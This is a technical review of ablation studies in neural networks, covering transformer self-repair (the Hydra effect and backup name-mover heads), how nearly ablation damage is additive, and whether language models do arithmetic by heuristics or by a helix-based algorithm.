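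When researchers removed an attention layer, in their examples one later attention layer contributed much more than before, while most of the others barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the logit of the model's top answer, also pushed it down less. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. When attention layer 23 of 32 was removed, its direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts, and nearly all of that compensation came from the MLPs.

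The picture is messier for single heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed heads one at a time by resample ablation, in several families of models and on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

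Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where they had the largest direct effect. The repair was usually partial, and it varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it might seem, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still rank near the top when their effects are greatly underestimated. It is a bigger problem for additivity, which depends on how much damage each removal does, not just on how the heads rank.

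### Where the compensation comes from

Compensation can come from heads that contribute more, from components that suppress the answer less, or from normalisation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, give an exact way to separate these on the IOI task. Let $L$ be the direct contribution to the margin that the removed heads used to make. Then

$$\text{damage} = L - R - B - N,$$

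where $R$ is the reduction in suppression, $B$ is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. Without any response, the damage would be $L$. When they zeroed the ten most important name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL, the response restored 0.97 logits: 0.32 from reduced suppression, 0.51 from the other components and the remaining 0.14 from normalisation.

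Reduced suppression is easy to mistake for a backup. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the margin and a later component responds to that signal by subtracting 0.7, so together they add 0.3. Removing the head also removes the signal that triggers the subtraction, so the margin falls by only 0.3. Removing the suppressor alone raises the margin by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 0.3. The interaction is therefore 0.3 − (0.3 − 0.7) = +0.7. A positive interaction normally indicates redundancy, but here the two components do opposite jobs and neither can replace the other.

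Rushing and Nanda traced part of this effect to small numbers of MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 of these neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron in the last layer compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

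Normalisation can compensate even when no other component changes its output. Before the unembedding, most transformers apply LayerNorm or a close relative, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the divisor falls to some smaller $S'$ and everything that remains gets larger. For a head in the last layer with no components after it,

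$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets almost two fifths of the 0.5 drop.

Ablating one head in Pythia-160M shrank the normalisation divisor on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get this figure, and they treat it as a rough indication.

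### Why would a network repair itself?

It is odd that a model can compensate for missing heads, since nobody removes them while it is in use. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step and so favours networks with spare capacity. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, though it may still strengthen the effect in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would have a similar result to dropout, but they didn't test this.

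Self-repair may instead be a by-product of how models build up an answer. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, which Rushing and Nanda discuss, the residual stream holds a draft answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads can copy a name, but once an early head has copied it, later heads have little error left to reduce. In support of this hypothesis, Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads begin to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. They also note that some basic types of head don't seem to be repaired at all, which is evidence against it.

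Gupta and colleagues offer the related explanation that suppression may exist to correct an overshoot. In the four smallest of six Pythia models, the margin read from intermediate layers rises above its final value and then falls. Removing a name-copying head would leave less overshoot to correct. The two largest models don't overshoot, and the largest has much less suppression to release. This fits the explanation, but it is only a correlation.

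### Removing the backups as well

If backups hide the importance of the name movers, removing both groups should reveal it. Gong and colleagues removed both from GPT-2 small using zero ablation. The margin before ablation was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single damages | Damage from joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

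Damage was roughly additive within a random set of equal size and within each group, so testing the name movers only against one another would have shown nothing unusual. The redundancy is between the groups, because removing both does 0.72 more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. About half the margin still remains after all 11 heads are removed.

Their method for finding such backups, conditional co-ablation, ranks heads by how much more they matter once a chosen set is missing. Let $P$ be the set of name movers and $z_M$ the model's logits after the removal of a set $M$. The score for a head $u$ is

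$$\mathcal{E}\big(z_P - z_{P \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Subtracting the second term removes the importance the head already had. The remainder reflects interactions of every order between $u$ and the name movers.

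The comparison is necessary because tests on the intact model can miss a perfect backup. Gong and colleagues construct a network in which a backup's output contributes to the answer only to the extent that the main signal is missing. While that signal is present, neither removing the backup nor calculating its gradient shows any effect, so these tests can't distinguish the backup from a useless head.

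On the IOI task, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best of the standard attribution methods, which estimate each head's effect on the answer in the intact model, scored 66.5%, and guessing would score 50%. The ranking was weaker at the top, with only four of the eight known backups among its first eight heads. Comparing the model before and after the removal also matters more than the formula used, since a gradient method applied at both points scored 93.8%. Measuring which heads were active at the same time as the name movers scored 93% without removing anything.

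Several controls support the result:

- The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 closest to the name movers in depth, damage and effect on the output. Removing these instead gave scores of about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.
- Holding the normalisation divisors at their intact values raised the score to 98.3%. The backups kept about four fifths of their increase in importance, so normalisation didn't produce it.
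- After removing the name movers, the researchers held the eight backups at their intact outputs, which prevented them from responding. The margin fell by a further 0.57.
- The original labels came from an experiment that removed the name movers, which might favour a method that does the same. On a second set of five likely backups, chosen without removing anything, the method scored 98.3%.

The identified backup heads account for only part of the compensation. Removing the name movers raised the backups' combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. Those heads include the negative name movers, so part of their increase is probably due to weaker suppression.

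Evidence from other models is weaker, because no one has labelled their backup heads. In eight models from six families, Gong and colleagues removed four heads that help continue repeated sequences, along with ten more that their method selected. This did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the same four plus ten random heads. But removing heads that matter regardless of what else is missing would also do more damage than removing random ones, and a gradient method that used only the intact model did about as well on average. In a more direct test, they compared each head's score from their method with how much the head repaired, across four mechanisms in GPT-2 small. The average rank correlation was only 0.12.

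### How self-repair bends an ablation curve

A network made only of simple rules can produce a plateau and then a steep fall. Suppose ten components can each add up to 0.6 to the correct answer, but each contributes only as much as is needed to keep their total at 3.0. The rival answer starts 2.0 ahead, so the intact margin is 1.0. The margin stays at 1.0 for the first five removals because the remaining components contribute more. After that they have no spare capacity, and each removal lowers the margin by 0.6. The margin is 0.4 after six removals and −0.2 after seven, so the network's answer changes at the seventh.

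In a single run, this compensation looks like a bottleneck that the researcher happened to reach on the seventh removal. To tell them apart, the researcher can remove the seventh component alone from the intact network. This does no damage here, but it would destroy a network that depended on that component. The researcher can also repeat the run in other orders. This network always fails at the seventh removal, while a network with one indispensable component fails whenever that component is removed.

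The order in which heads are removed can greatly change the shape of the curve, as it does in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers first lowers the margin by an average of 0.09 per head, and then removing the eight backups lowers it by 0.13 per head, so the curve hardly bends. Removing the backups first lowers the margin by 0.04 per head, and then removing the name movers lowers it by 0.33 per head. The second curve suggests that the model depends on three crucial heads, although removing the same three first lowers the margin by only 0.28 in total.

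Self-repair also makes it risky to compare models of different sizes. Gupta and colleagues removed name-copying heads from six Pythia models until the lost direct contribution reached 0.5 logits in each. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensation left the margin 0.05 higher than before. In the largest, with 12 billion, the margin still fell by 0.38. The removed heads contributed the same amount in both models, so the larger model's curve is steeper at this point because the rest of its network compensated less.

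### Redundancy or response?

Removing component A may cause only a small loss because component B was already supplying the same signal, giving the network more of it than it needed, or because B changed its output once A was gone. The first kind of redundancy is present in the intact network's activations, while the second appears only under ablation. Removing A and B together reveals both kinds but can't distinguish them, so it needs to be combined with freezing, which holds chosen parts of the network at their values from the intact run.

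| Why removing A alone does little | Removing A with later components frozen | Removing A with only normalisation frozen | Removing A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| B already supplies the same signal | Still little damage | Still little damage | Much more damage |
| B contributes more once A is gone | More damage | Still little damage | Much more damage |
| B was suppressing A's signal | More damage | Still little damage | No more damage than removing A |
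| Normalisation enlarges what is left | Still little damage | More damage | Depends on B |
| A does little | Still little damage | Still little damage | No more damage than removing B |

These are idealised results, and freezing also blocks any damage that would have passed through the frozen components. For example, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by directing the name movers, so removing them while the name movers are frozen would look almost harmless. It is safer to freeze only the suspected backups, as Gong and colleagues did. The weakness of joint removal is that it tests only the sets somebody thinks of trying. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads, their circuit and the full model responded alike, but a search for the worst case found sets where the two differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original margin.

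"Triggered" compensation need not involve a switch. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the signal from two name movers gradually, from its normal value to its value on the same sentence with the names exchanged. As the signal weakened, seven of the ten later heads they tested contributed more to the right answer, or opposed it less, along a straight line. The contribution of a head that came into use only once the signal was lost would have stayed flat and then risen. The largest response came from one of the negative name movers, with a slope seven times the next largest. They conclude that ablation reveals a dependence already at work in the intact model and doesn't recruit anything new.

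Gong and colleagues' measurements fit this gradual account better than their own description of the backups as dormant. As they scaled the name movers down in quarter steps, the average damage from removing a backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. So the backups already did a little in the intact model, and their importance grew in proportion to the reduction in the name movers. However, Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levels off when the signal goes beyond its normal range, and mean ablation put one of the two name movers outside that range on 40% of sentence pairs. The choice of replacement value therefore affects both how much damage and how much self-repair a researcher sees.

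## How nearly additive are trained networks?

In the IOI circuit, the summed damage from removing components one at a time can be about half the damage from removing them together. But that circuit is known partly for its backup heads, so it may be a poor guide to networks in general. A fairer test is to remove many components at random and check whether a sum of fixed scores, one per component, predicts the result.

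### Random removals

Shah and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers and language models, using a method they call COAR (component attribution via regression). They zero the weights of a random set of components, record the margin on one image, and repeat this tens of thousands of times with new sets. Linear regression then finds a constant $b$ and one score $w_i$ per component that bring the two sides of this equation as close together as possible:

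$$\text{margin without } S \approx b + \sum_{i \notin S} w_i$$

They then remove new random sets and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual margins, averaged over images.

Their smallest residual network was a ResNet-18 with 2,306 filters, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each image, they fitted the scores to 50,000 random removals of 10% of the filters. The correlation was 0.74 on new sets of the same size, 0.70 when they removed 12.5% of the filters and 0.68 at 15%. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, it was 0.65 with 5% removed. When they instead predicted each result by summing the effects of single removals, the correlation was only 0.34.

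| Network and test | Components | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 0.74 | 55% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 0.65 | 42% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 31,728 neurons | 0.65 | 42% |
| One-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 neurons | 0.85 | 72% |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 0.85 | 72% |
| Phi-2, yes/no questions | 55,552 blocks of weight vectors | 0.66 | 44% |

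The last column is the square of the correlation, so it is only approximate where the correlation is an average over many examples. The results for GPT-2 and Phi-2 (a later and larger language model from Microsoft) come from removing 2.5% of the components. GPT-2's score is the margin averaged over every token in a story, which probably smooths out irregularities, while Phi-2's is the margin on a single answer. GPT-2's higher figure therefore doesn't show that it is more additive than Phi-2.

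### What the correlation leaves out

Even a near-perfect correlation between predicted and actual damage wouldn't establish additivity. Suppose a network has 2,000 components, half of which matter, and the damage is the square of the number of important components removed. A random set of 200 components contains about 100 important ones, give or take 7, so removing it causes about 10,000 units of damage. Over such a narrow range a square is almost a straight line, so adding up fixed scores for the removed components predicts the damage with a correlation above 0.99. But removing one important component alone causes 1 unit of damage, so the separate damages for a typical set add up to about 100, a hundredth of the actual damage.

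The correlation doesn't capture this because Shah and colleagues calculate it over sets of equal size. It reflects how well the scores identify the more harmful sets, but not how damage grows as more components are removed, which is what an ablation curve plots.

The fitted scores also differ from the damage done by removing one component alone. Suppose A and B back each other up, so that removing both lowers performance by one point and removing either alone has no effect. If 10% of the components are missing at random, B is missing about 10% of the time, and A's fitted score is about 0.1. With 75% missing, it would be about 0.75. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports results that fit this pattern. Removing single heads made no significant difference on most samples. When the researchers scored heads by removing more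 than half of them at a time, they needed fewer heads to reproduce the model's behaviour than when they removed smaller shares.

So fixed scores can predict the damage from joint removals moderately well even where single damages predict it badly. Additivity as defined here requires the single damages to be good predictors, and on the ImageNet network they explained only about 12% of the variation.

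Interactions account for only part of the remaining variation. The correlation on the ResNet-18 fell from about 0.7 to 0.65 with a fifth as many random removals, so it might rise a little with more data.

Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose which filters to remove. Removing eight of the ResNet-50's 22,720 filters cut its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without lowering its overall accuracy. This is a harder test than predicting the effect of random removals, because a deliberately chosen set may not behave like the random ones. But it tests only whether removing the set has the intended effect, which could happen even if the filters' separate effects don't sum to the combined effect.

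### Does a good linear fit indicate heuristics?

Shah and colleagues found at least a moderate linear fit in every type of network they tried, although they had no theoretical reason to expect one and describe the linear model as misspecified. This suggests that additivity is not a mark of heuristics, because if it were, a good fit should be unusual in other kinds of network.

A defender of the additivity claim could reply that all these networks are bags of heuristics. That is plausible for image classifiers, which often rely on accidental cues such as the background. But if so, the method hasn't yet been tried on a network known to use a world model, and nobody knows whether the fit would be worse for such a network.

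The fit may also be due to the small size of the removals. Almost any smooth function looks linear if its inputs change only slightly, and these experiments removed a small share of very small parts. GPT-2's results support this explanation. Its scores came from removing 2.5% of its components, yet their predictions were more accurate when 1% was removed (a correlation of 0.89) and less accurate when 5% was removed (0.83). Phi-2's correlation also fell at 5%, to 0.58, but was no higher at 1% than at 2.5%.

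### A component and its bypass

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain why a component's measured effect depends on the rest of the network even when a researcher changes nothing else. Activation patching replaces one component's output with its value on a different input. Later layers also receive information about the original input through the skip connection or other heads in the same layer, which the paper calls the bypass. They process the bypass and the replaced output together, so the measured effect depends on how the two combine.

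Separating the parts takes four runs. Let $Y(r, m)$ be the score when the bypass carries input $r$ and the component's output comes from input $m$, with $o$ for the original input and $c$ for the other, "corrupted" one. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(o,o) - Y(o,c)}_{\text{damage}} = \underbrace{Y(c,o) - Y(c,c)}_{\text{effect alone}} + \text{interaction}.$$

The effect alone is what the component's original output adds when everything else comes from the corrupted input. The interaction is whatever remains. It is measured here in performance, so a negative value means the component matters less when the rest of the network has the original information.

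For GPT-2 small on the IOI task, with corrupted sentences in which no name occurs twice, some of these interactions are larger than the damage itself:

| Head | Effect alone | Interaction | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest name mover | 2.6 | −2.3 | 0.3 |
| Another name mover | 1.1 | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| Head that helps detect the repeated name | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| S-inhibition head | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
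| Negative name mover | −1.6 | 0.4 | −1.2 |

The strongest name mover seems to hardly matter if we measure only the damage from removing it. Measuring only the effect of restoring each head by itself would miss the heads that detect the repeated name, because restoring one of them has no effect while the heads that use its output are still processing the corrupted sentence.

### Curvature and distance

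The interaction has an exact formula. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass, and $\Psi$ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into a score. Then

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top} \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2 \Psi\|,$$

where $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$ (its curvature), averaged over the region between the four runs. If $\Psi$ is a straight-line function there, its second derivatives are zero and so is the interaction.

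Suppose, for example, that the score is $x^2$. Moving $x by $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ together changes the score by $2\delta_M\delta_B$ more than the sum of the changes from each move alone. Halving both moves cuts this interaction term to a quarter, but the component's own effect typically falls only by about half, so small changes look more additive than large ones.

Interactions should therefore be larger when the two inputs differ more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking GPT-2 small's heads by damage and by effect alone. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 on a grammar task where the inputs differ in one word. The correlation was about 0.51 on the Greater-Than task, where the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer later years. These tasks differ in many other ways, so the best comparison is within the IOI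 task. There the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used new names with no repetition. With new names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15.

### Interactions between removed components

Whether the damages from removing two components add up depends on the interaction between those components, not on the interaction between each component and its bypass. One of GPT-2 small's backup heads has an interaction of only −0.015 with the three name movers, even though its bypass interaction of −0.37 suggests redundancy, and so a larger effect once the name movers are gone. Another backup head has a bypass interaction of just −0.07, yet the damage from removing it rises from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers are gone.

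Tracr converts short, human-written programs into transformer weights, so the resulting network runs a known algorithm. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 Tracr programs and found that in 99 of them the bypass interaction was zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so an interaction can arise only when an operation combines the replaced variable with something else that differs between the two inputs.

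This shows that networks without bypass interactions needn't be bags of heuristics, but the damage from removing parts of a compiled program can still be non-additive. Suppose one component computes a variable and a second turns it into the answer. Replacing either component's output changes the answer completely, whatever the bypass carries, so both bypass interactions are zero. But the two components form a serial dependency, so their separate damages add up to twice the joint damage.

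The table compares the damage from removing parts of GPT-2 small jointly and separately. The first and last rows come from experiments by Gong and colleagues, and the others from Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

| Removed together | Sum of separate damages | Joint damage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −7% |
| 26 heads of the IOI circuit | 5.66 | 4.75 | −16% |
| 2 early MLPs, Greater-Than task | 0.89 | 1.11 | +24% |
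| IOI circuit and all other heads, as two groups | 6.19 | 3.68 | −41% |
| 3 name movers and 8 backups | 0.67 | 1.30 | +94% |

The second row looks fairly additive only because large interactions cancel. The four S-inhibition heads depend on nine earlier heads that detect the repeated name, and all 36 interactions between the two groups are negative, totaling −3.49 in damage. The eight interactions between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers are positive, totaling +2.62 in damage. These positive interactions reflect weaker suppression, not backups, because the negative name movers do less harm once an S-inhibition head is removed.

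In the Greater-Than task, removing one MLP lowers performance by 0.374 and removing another lowers it by 0.517, but removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is more than the sum. Michael Hanna and colleagues, who first mapped this circuit in 2023, described the early MLPs largely as a chain in which each relies on those before it. In a pure chain, every interaction would be negative, meaning that removing two MLPs together would lower performance by less than the sum of their separate effects. Four of the six pairs do have negative interactions, but MLP 2 has positive ones with MLP 1 and MLP 3, so it seems to do some of the same work as they do.

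The fourth row reflects how the other 118 heads switch from helping to harming once the circuit is removed. Removing these heads lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone. Removing all the heads lowered the margin less than removing the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, so a few odd sentences can't explain the result.

Additive predictions can still be the best available when data are scarce. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports an exploratory test on pairs of IOI heads, using three prompts. Researchers fitted a model to the effects of changing one head at a time, then used it to predict the effects of changing both. With additive terms alone, the model explained a median of 70% of the variation. Adding interaction terms made its predictions far worse than guessing the average, because changing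 one head at a time gives almost no information about interactions. When researchers fitted both versions to joint changes, the additive version explained 60% of the variation and the version with interactions explained 42%. The heads may still interact, since badly estimated interaction terms can make predictions worse than leaving those terms out.

### Components in different layers

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) makes some progress toward calculating, from a network's weights, how far damages will depart from additivity. It shows that the interaction between components in two different layers equals a second derivative averaged over the path from the intact network to the ablated one, much like the bypass formula. This result is exact, but it doesn't limit how large the interaction can be. A limit would require tracking how a disturbance grows through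 every layer in between.

Khemais derives an upper limit on how much an attention head's output can respond to a change at one earlier token. The limit held at all 12 places tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. But the version of the limit calculated from the weights alone was typically about 170,000 times the measured response. Multiplying such limits across several layers would probably make them useless.

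Khemais trained five small four-layer transformers on an artificial task and removed task-related directions from two or more layers at once, in 18 combinations. The sum of the damage from ablating each layer separately differed from the damage from ablating them together by a median of 0.59 logits. The sum of the removed parts' direct contributions in the intact network, which ignores how later layers respond, differed by a median of 0.30. This cruder method may have been more accurate because the damage from ablating one layer includes disruption to later layers, so adding the damage across layers can count the same disruption twice.

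Khemais removed one head and one MLP together in Qwen on three IOI sentence pairs. The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7%, 12% and 33% of their combined size. Three cases are too few to establish a typical figure, but they show that sizeable interactions also occur in a model more recent than GPT-2.

### What makes a network look additive

How nearly additive a network appears probably depends most on how much of it is removed. Fixed scores did fairly well when Shah and colleagues removed between 1% and 15% of the components. When Butler and colleagues removed about half the attention heads in groups of layers, a model with interactions led to a better choice of heads to keep than an additive one did.

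Dividing a network more finely can shrink the interactions between pairs of parts while making the total failure of additivity larger. Suppose that removing a fraction $x$ of some mechanism causes damage of $x^2$. If the mechanism is one component, its single damage is 1, the same as the damage from removing all of it. If a researcher divides it into ten equal parts, removing each part alone causes damage of 0.01, and any two parts have an interaction of only 0.02, so a test on pairs would find almost nothing. But the ten single damages add up to 0.1, a tenth of the damage from removing the whole mechanism.

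The choice of metric can create or hide interactions. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports experiments on induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. In four models, researchers removed the five strongest of these heads and, separately, the rest of a larger group. The damage from the two removals added up to well over the damage from removing the whole group at once. The paper takes this as a sign that the parts overlap, but the score may be partly responsible. It measures how much of the benefit of repetition is lost. If each removal destroys most of that benefit, the two losses will add up to more than 100% even if the parts work independently. In the Greater-Than experiment, the score is a difference between average logits, so the extra damage can't come from a limit of this kind.

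The choice of inputs matters because replacing a component's output does no measurable damage if the new output is nearly the same as the original. Swapping the two names in an IOI sentence makes the effects look more additive, but the swapped sentence also contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition give nearly the same output on both sentences. All four induction heads then drop out of the 26 highest-ranked heads, although one of them ranks second when the corrupted sentence has no repetition. Part of the apparent additivity therefore arises because the swap leaves much of the mechanism undisturbed.

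None of these influences depends on whether a network uses heuristics or a world model. A difference in measured additivity between two networks is evidence about how they work only if the experimenter removed similar shares of similar-sized parts, used the same score, and disturbed the mechanism to a similar degree in both.

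## What do ablations show about arithmetic in language models?

Researchers' most direct arguments that a language model uses a bag of heuristics are about arithmetic. The task suits ablation because each prompt has one right answer, and the exact procedure that a model could have learned instead of heuristics is well known. But two groups that studied 8-billion-parameter models from Meta's Llama 3 family got quite different results. Nikankin and colleagues found thousands of neurons that each contribute a little. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer whose removal destroys most of the model's ability to add.

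### Thousands of small rules

Nikankin and colleagues gave Llama3-8B prompts such as "226 − 68 =", using all four basic operations and numbers from 0 to 300. The model has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it has to produce the entire answer in one step. They identified which parts of the network matter by swapping in activations from other prompts. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the "=" position, where the MLPs in roughly the second half of the network compute the answer.

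The model still answered correctly when the researchers kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of those MLPs, about 1.5% of the total, and mean-ablated the rest. They then sorted the top 3,200 neurons for each operation by the pattern each responds to. Some respond when a number falls in a certain range, some when it leaves a certain remainder, and some when it contains certain digits. The researchers counted a neuron as matching a pattern if the pattern covered at least 60% of the prompts the neuron responded to most strongly, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one.

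That figure needs some caution because the researchers wrote the rules after looking at the neurons, and the list is long, including 83 remainder rules for each operand and another 83 for the result. Ablation gives better evidence that the labels mean something. Removing all the neurons of one type caused an average drop of 29 points on the prompts the rule covers, and usually a smaller drop on other prompts.

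In a second experiment, the researchers used each prompt's numbers to predict which rules should apply, then removed the neurons that best fitted those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of random neurons belonging to other rules. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer left accuracy near zero both in the fully trained Pythia-6.9B and at earlier checkpoints.

### Working through 226 − 68

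The correct answer is 158. Suppose the model applies four rules, and each adds 1 to the logit of every number it covers. The first rule is modelled on the real neuron that promotes answers from 150 to 180. The other three are invented, but Nikankin and colleagues describe rules of the same types.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | Tens digit is 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
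| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No single rule identifies 158, but it is the only number below 1,000 that satisfies all four. Its margin over 148 is 2 and is perfectly additive, with the range rule and the tens-digit rule each adding 1 and the other two adding nothing.

The margin between 158 and its strongest rival is only 1, and the effects of removing rules on this margin aren't additive. Removing the range rule leaves 158 tied with 258, removing the "ends in 8" rule leaves it tied with 156, and removing the tens-digit rule leaves it tied with 168. Each removal reduces the margin by 1, for a sum of 3, but removing all three rules together also reduces it by only 1, because the result is still a tie. The rules don't affect one another, and each excludes different wrong answers, but this pattern of damage looks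 like a serial dependency.

So a pure bag of heuristics can look like a set of indispensable parts when there are many possible answers. This effect couldn't appear in the voting network, which chose between only two answers.

### Additive, or only joint?

Neither of these ablation experiments tests additivity. They show that the neurons contribute jointly, but this would also be true if the neurons were backups for one another or worked in sequence. Nikankin and colleagues measured the effect of removals on accuracy rather than on the correct answer's logit relative to that of a fixed alternative, and they did not report interactions between neurons.

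In their account, some of the neurons respond to both operands and directly raise the logits of suitable answers. Others respond to only one operand and often write information that later layers use. Removing one of these single-operand neurons should change what neurons in later layers do, so the earlier and later neurons should interact through a serial dependency.

They also compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly higher for the right ones. This is weak support for a simple vote. It isn't evidence against one either, because a vote depends on the correct answer's lead over other answers, and the comparison left out the neurons' contributions to those other answers.

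The missing measurement of pairwise interactions would take little compute. *Perturbation Probing* (2026), which looks for neurons that control the behaviour of aligned language models, measured 184 pairwise interactions among the top 30 neurons of Llama-3.2-3B. With 16 prompts, that takes about 3,000 runs of a small model, plus the runs that remove one neuron at a time. The paper concluded that the interactions were noisy and didn't add up to a consistent correction. They could still be large on a particular prompt, and the result may not hold for arithmetic, but the same test would work there.

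### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models add by a recognisable algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three, the activations for a number $a$ lie close to a generalised helix, which has nine coordinates:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

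Each period $T$ gives a circle, like a clock face with $T$ hours. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a position, so the circle records the last digit. The circle with period 2 records whether the number is odd or even. A model can add $b$ to $a$ by rotating the position of $a$ on each circle through the angle for $b$, which is why this is called the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads bring both helices to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines the two helices.

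Removing the helix directions from GPT-J's activations for $a$, at most nine directions out of 4,096, did about as much harm as removing those activations entirely. This looks like a bottleneck in how the model represents its input. It is only weak evidence of how the model computes the answer, because any method of adding, including a bag of heuristics, requires the value of $a$.

The computation is more spread out. GPT-J needed 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, to get 80% of the prompts right when the other neurons were mean-ablated. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to those 4,587 neurons with values calculated from a helix formula, the model kept about 75% of that performance. This replacement is better evidence for the helix than the ablation is, because it shows that the neurons can work from helix coordinates alone.

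Their results also show that an ablation curve could rise or fall depending on the metric. Ablating some neurons raised the correct answer's logit on average but lowered accuracy. They suggest that the ablation greatly helped some prompts and did nothing for others.

### An algorithm that votes

The last step of the Clock algorithm can add up separate contributions from each circle. If each circle adds to a candidate answer's logit the cosine of the angle between that answer and the true sum, then the circle with period $T$ adds $1 - \cos(2\pi d/T)$ more to the true sum's logit than to the logit of an answer $d$ away.

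| Rival is off by | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.81 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 2.51 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

In this idealised model, the circles' leads add up exactly, so removing a circle reduces the total lead by the same amount whatever else is missing, as long as the rival stays fixed. Under the additivity claim, the model would count as a bag of heuristics, even though all the votes come from one algorithm and one representation of the sum.

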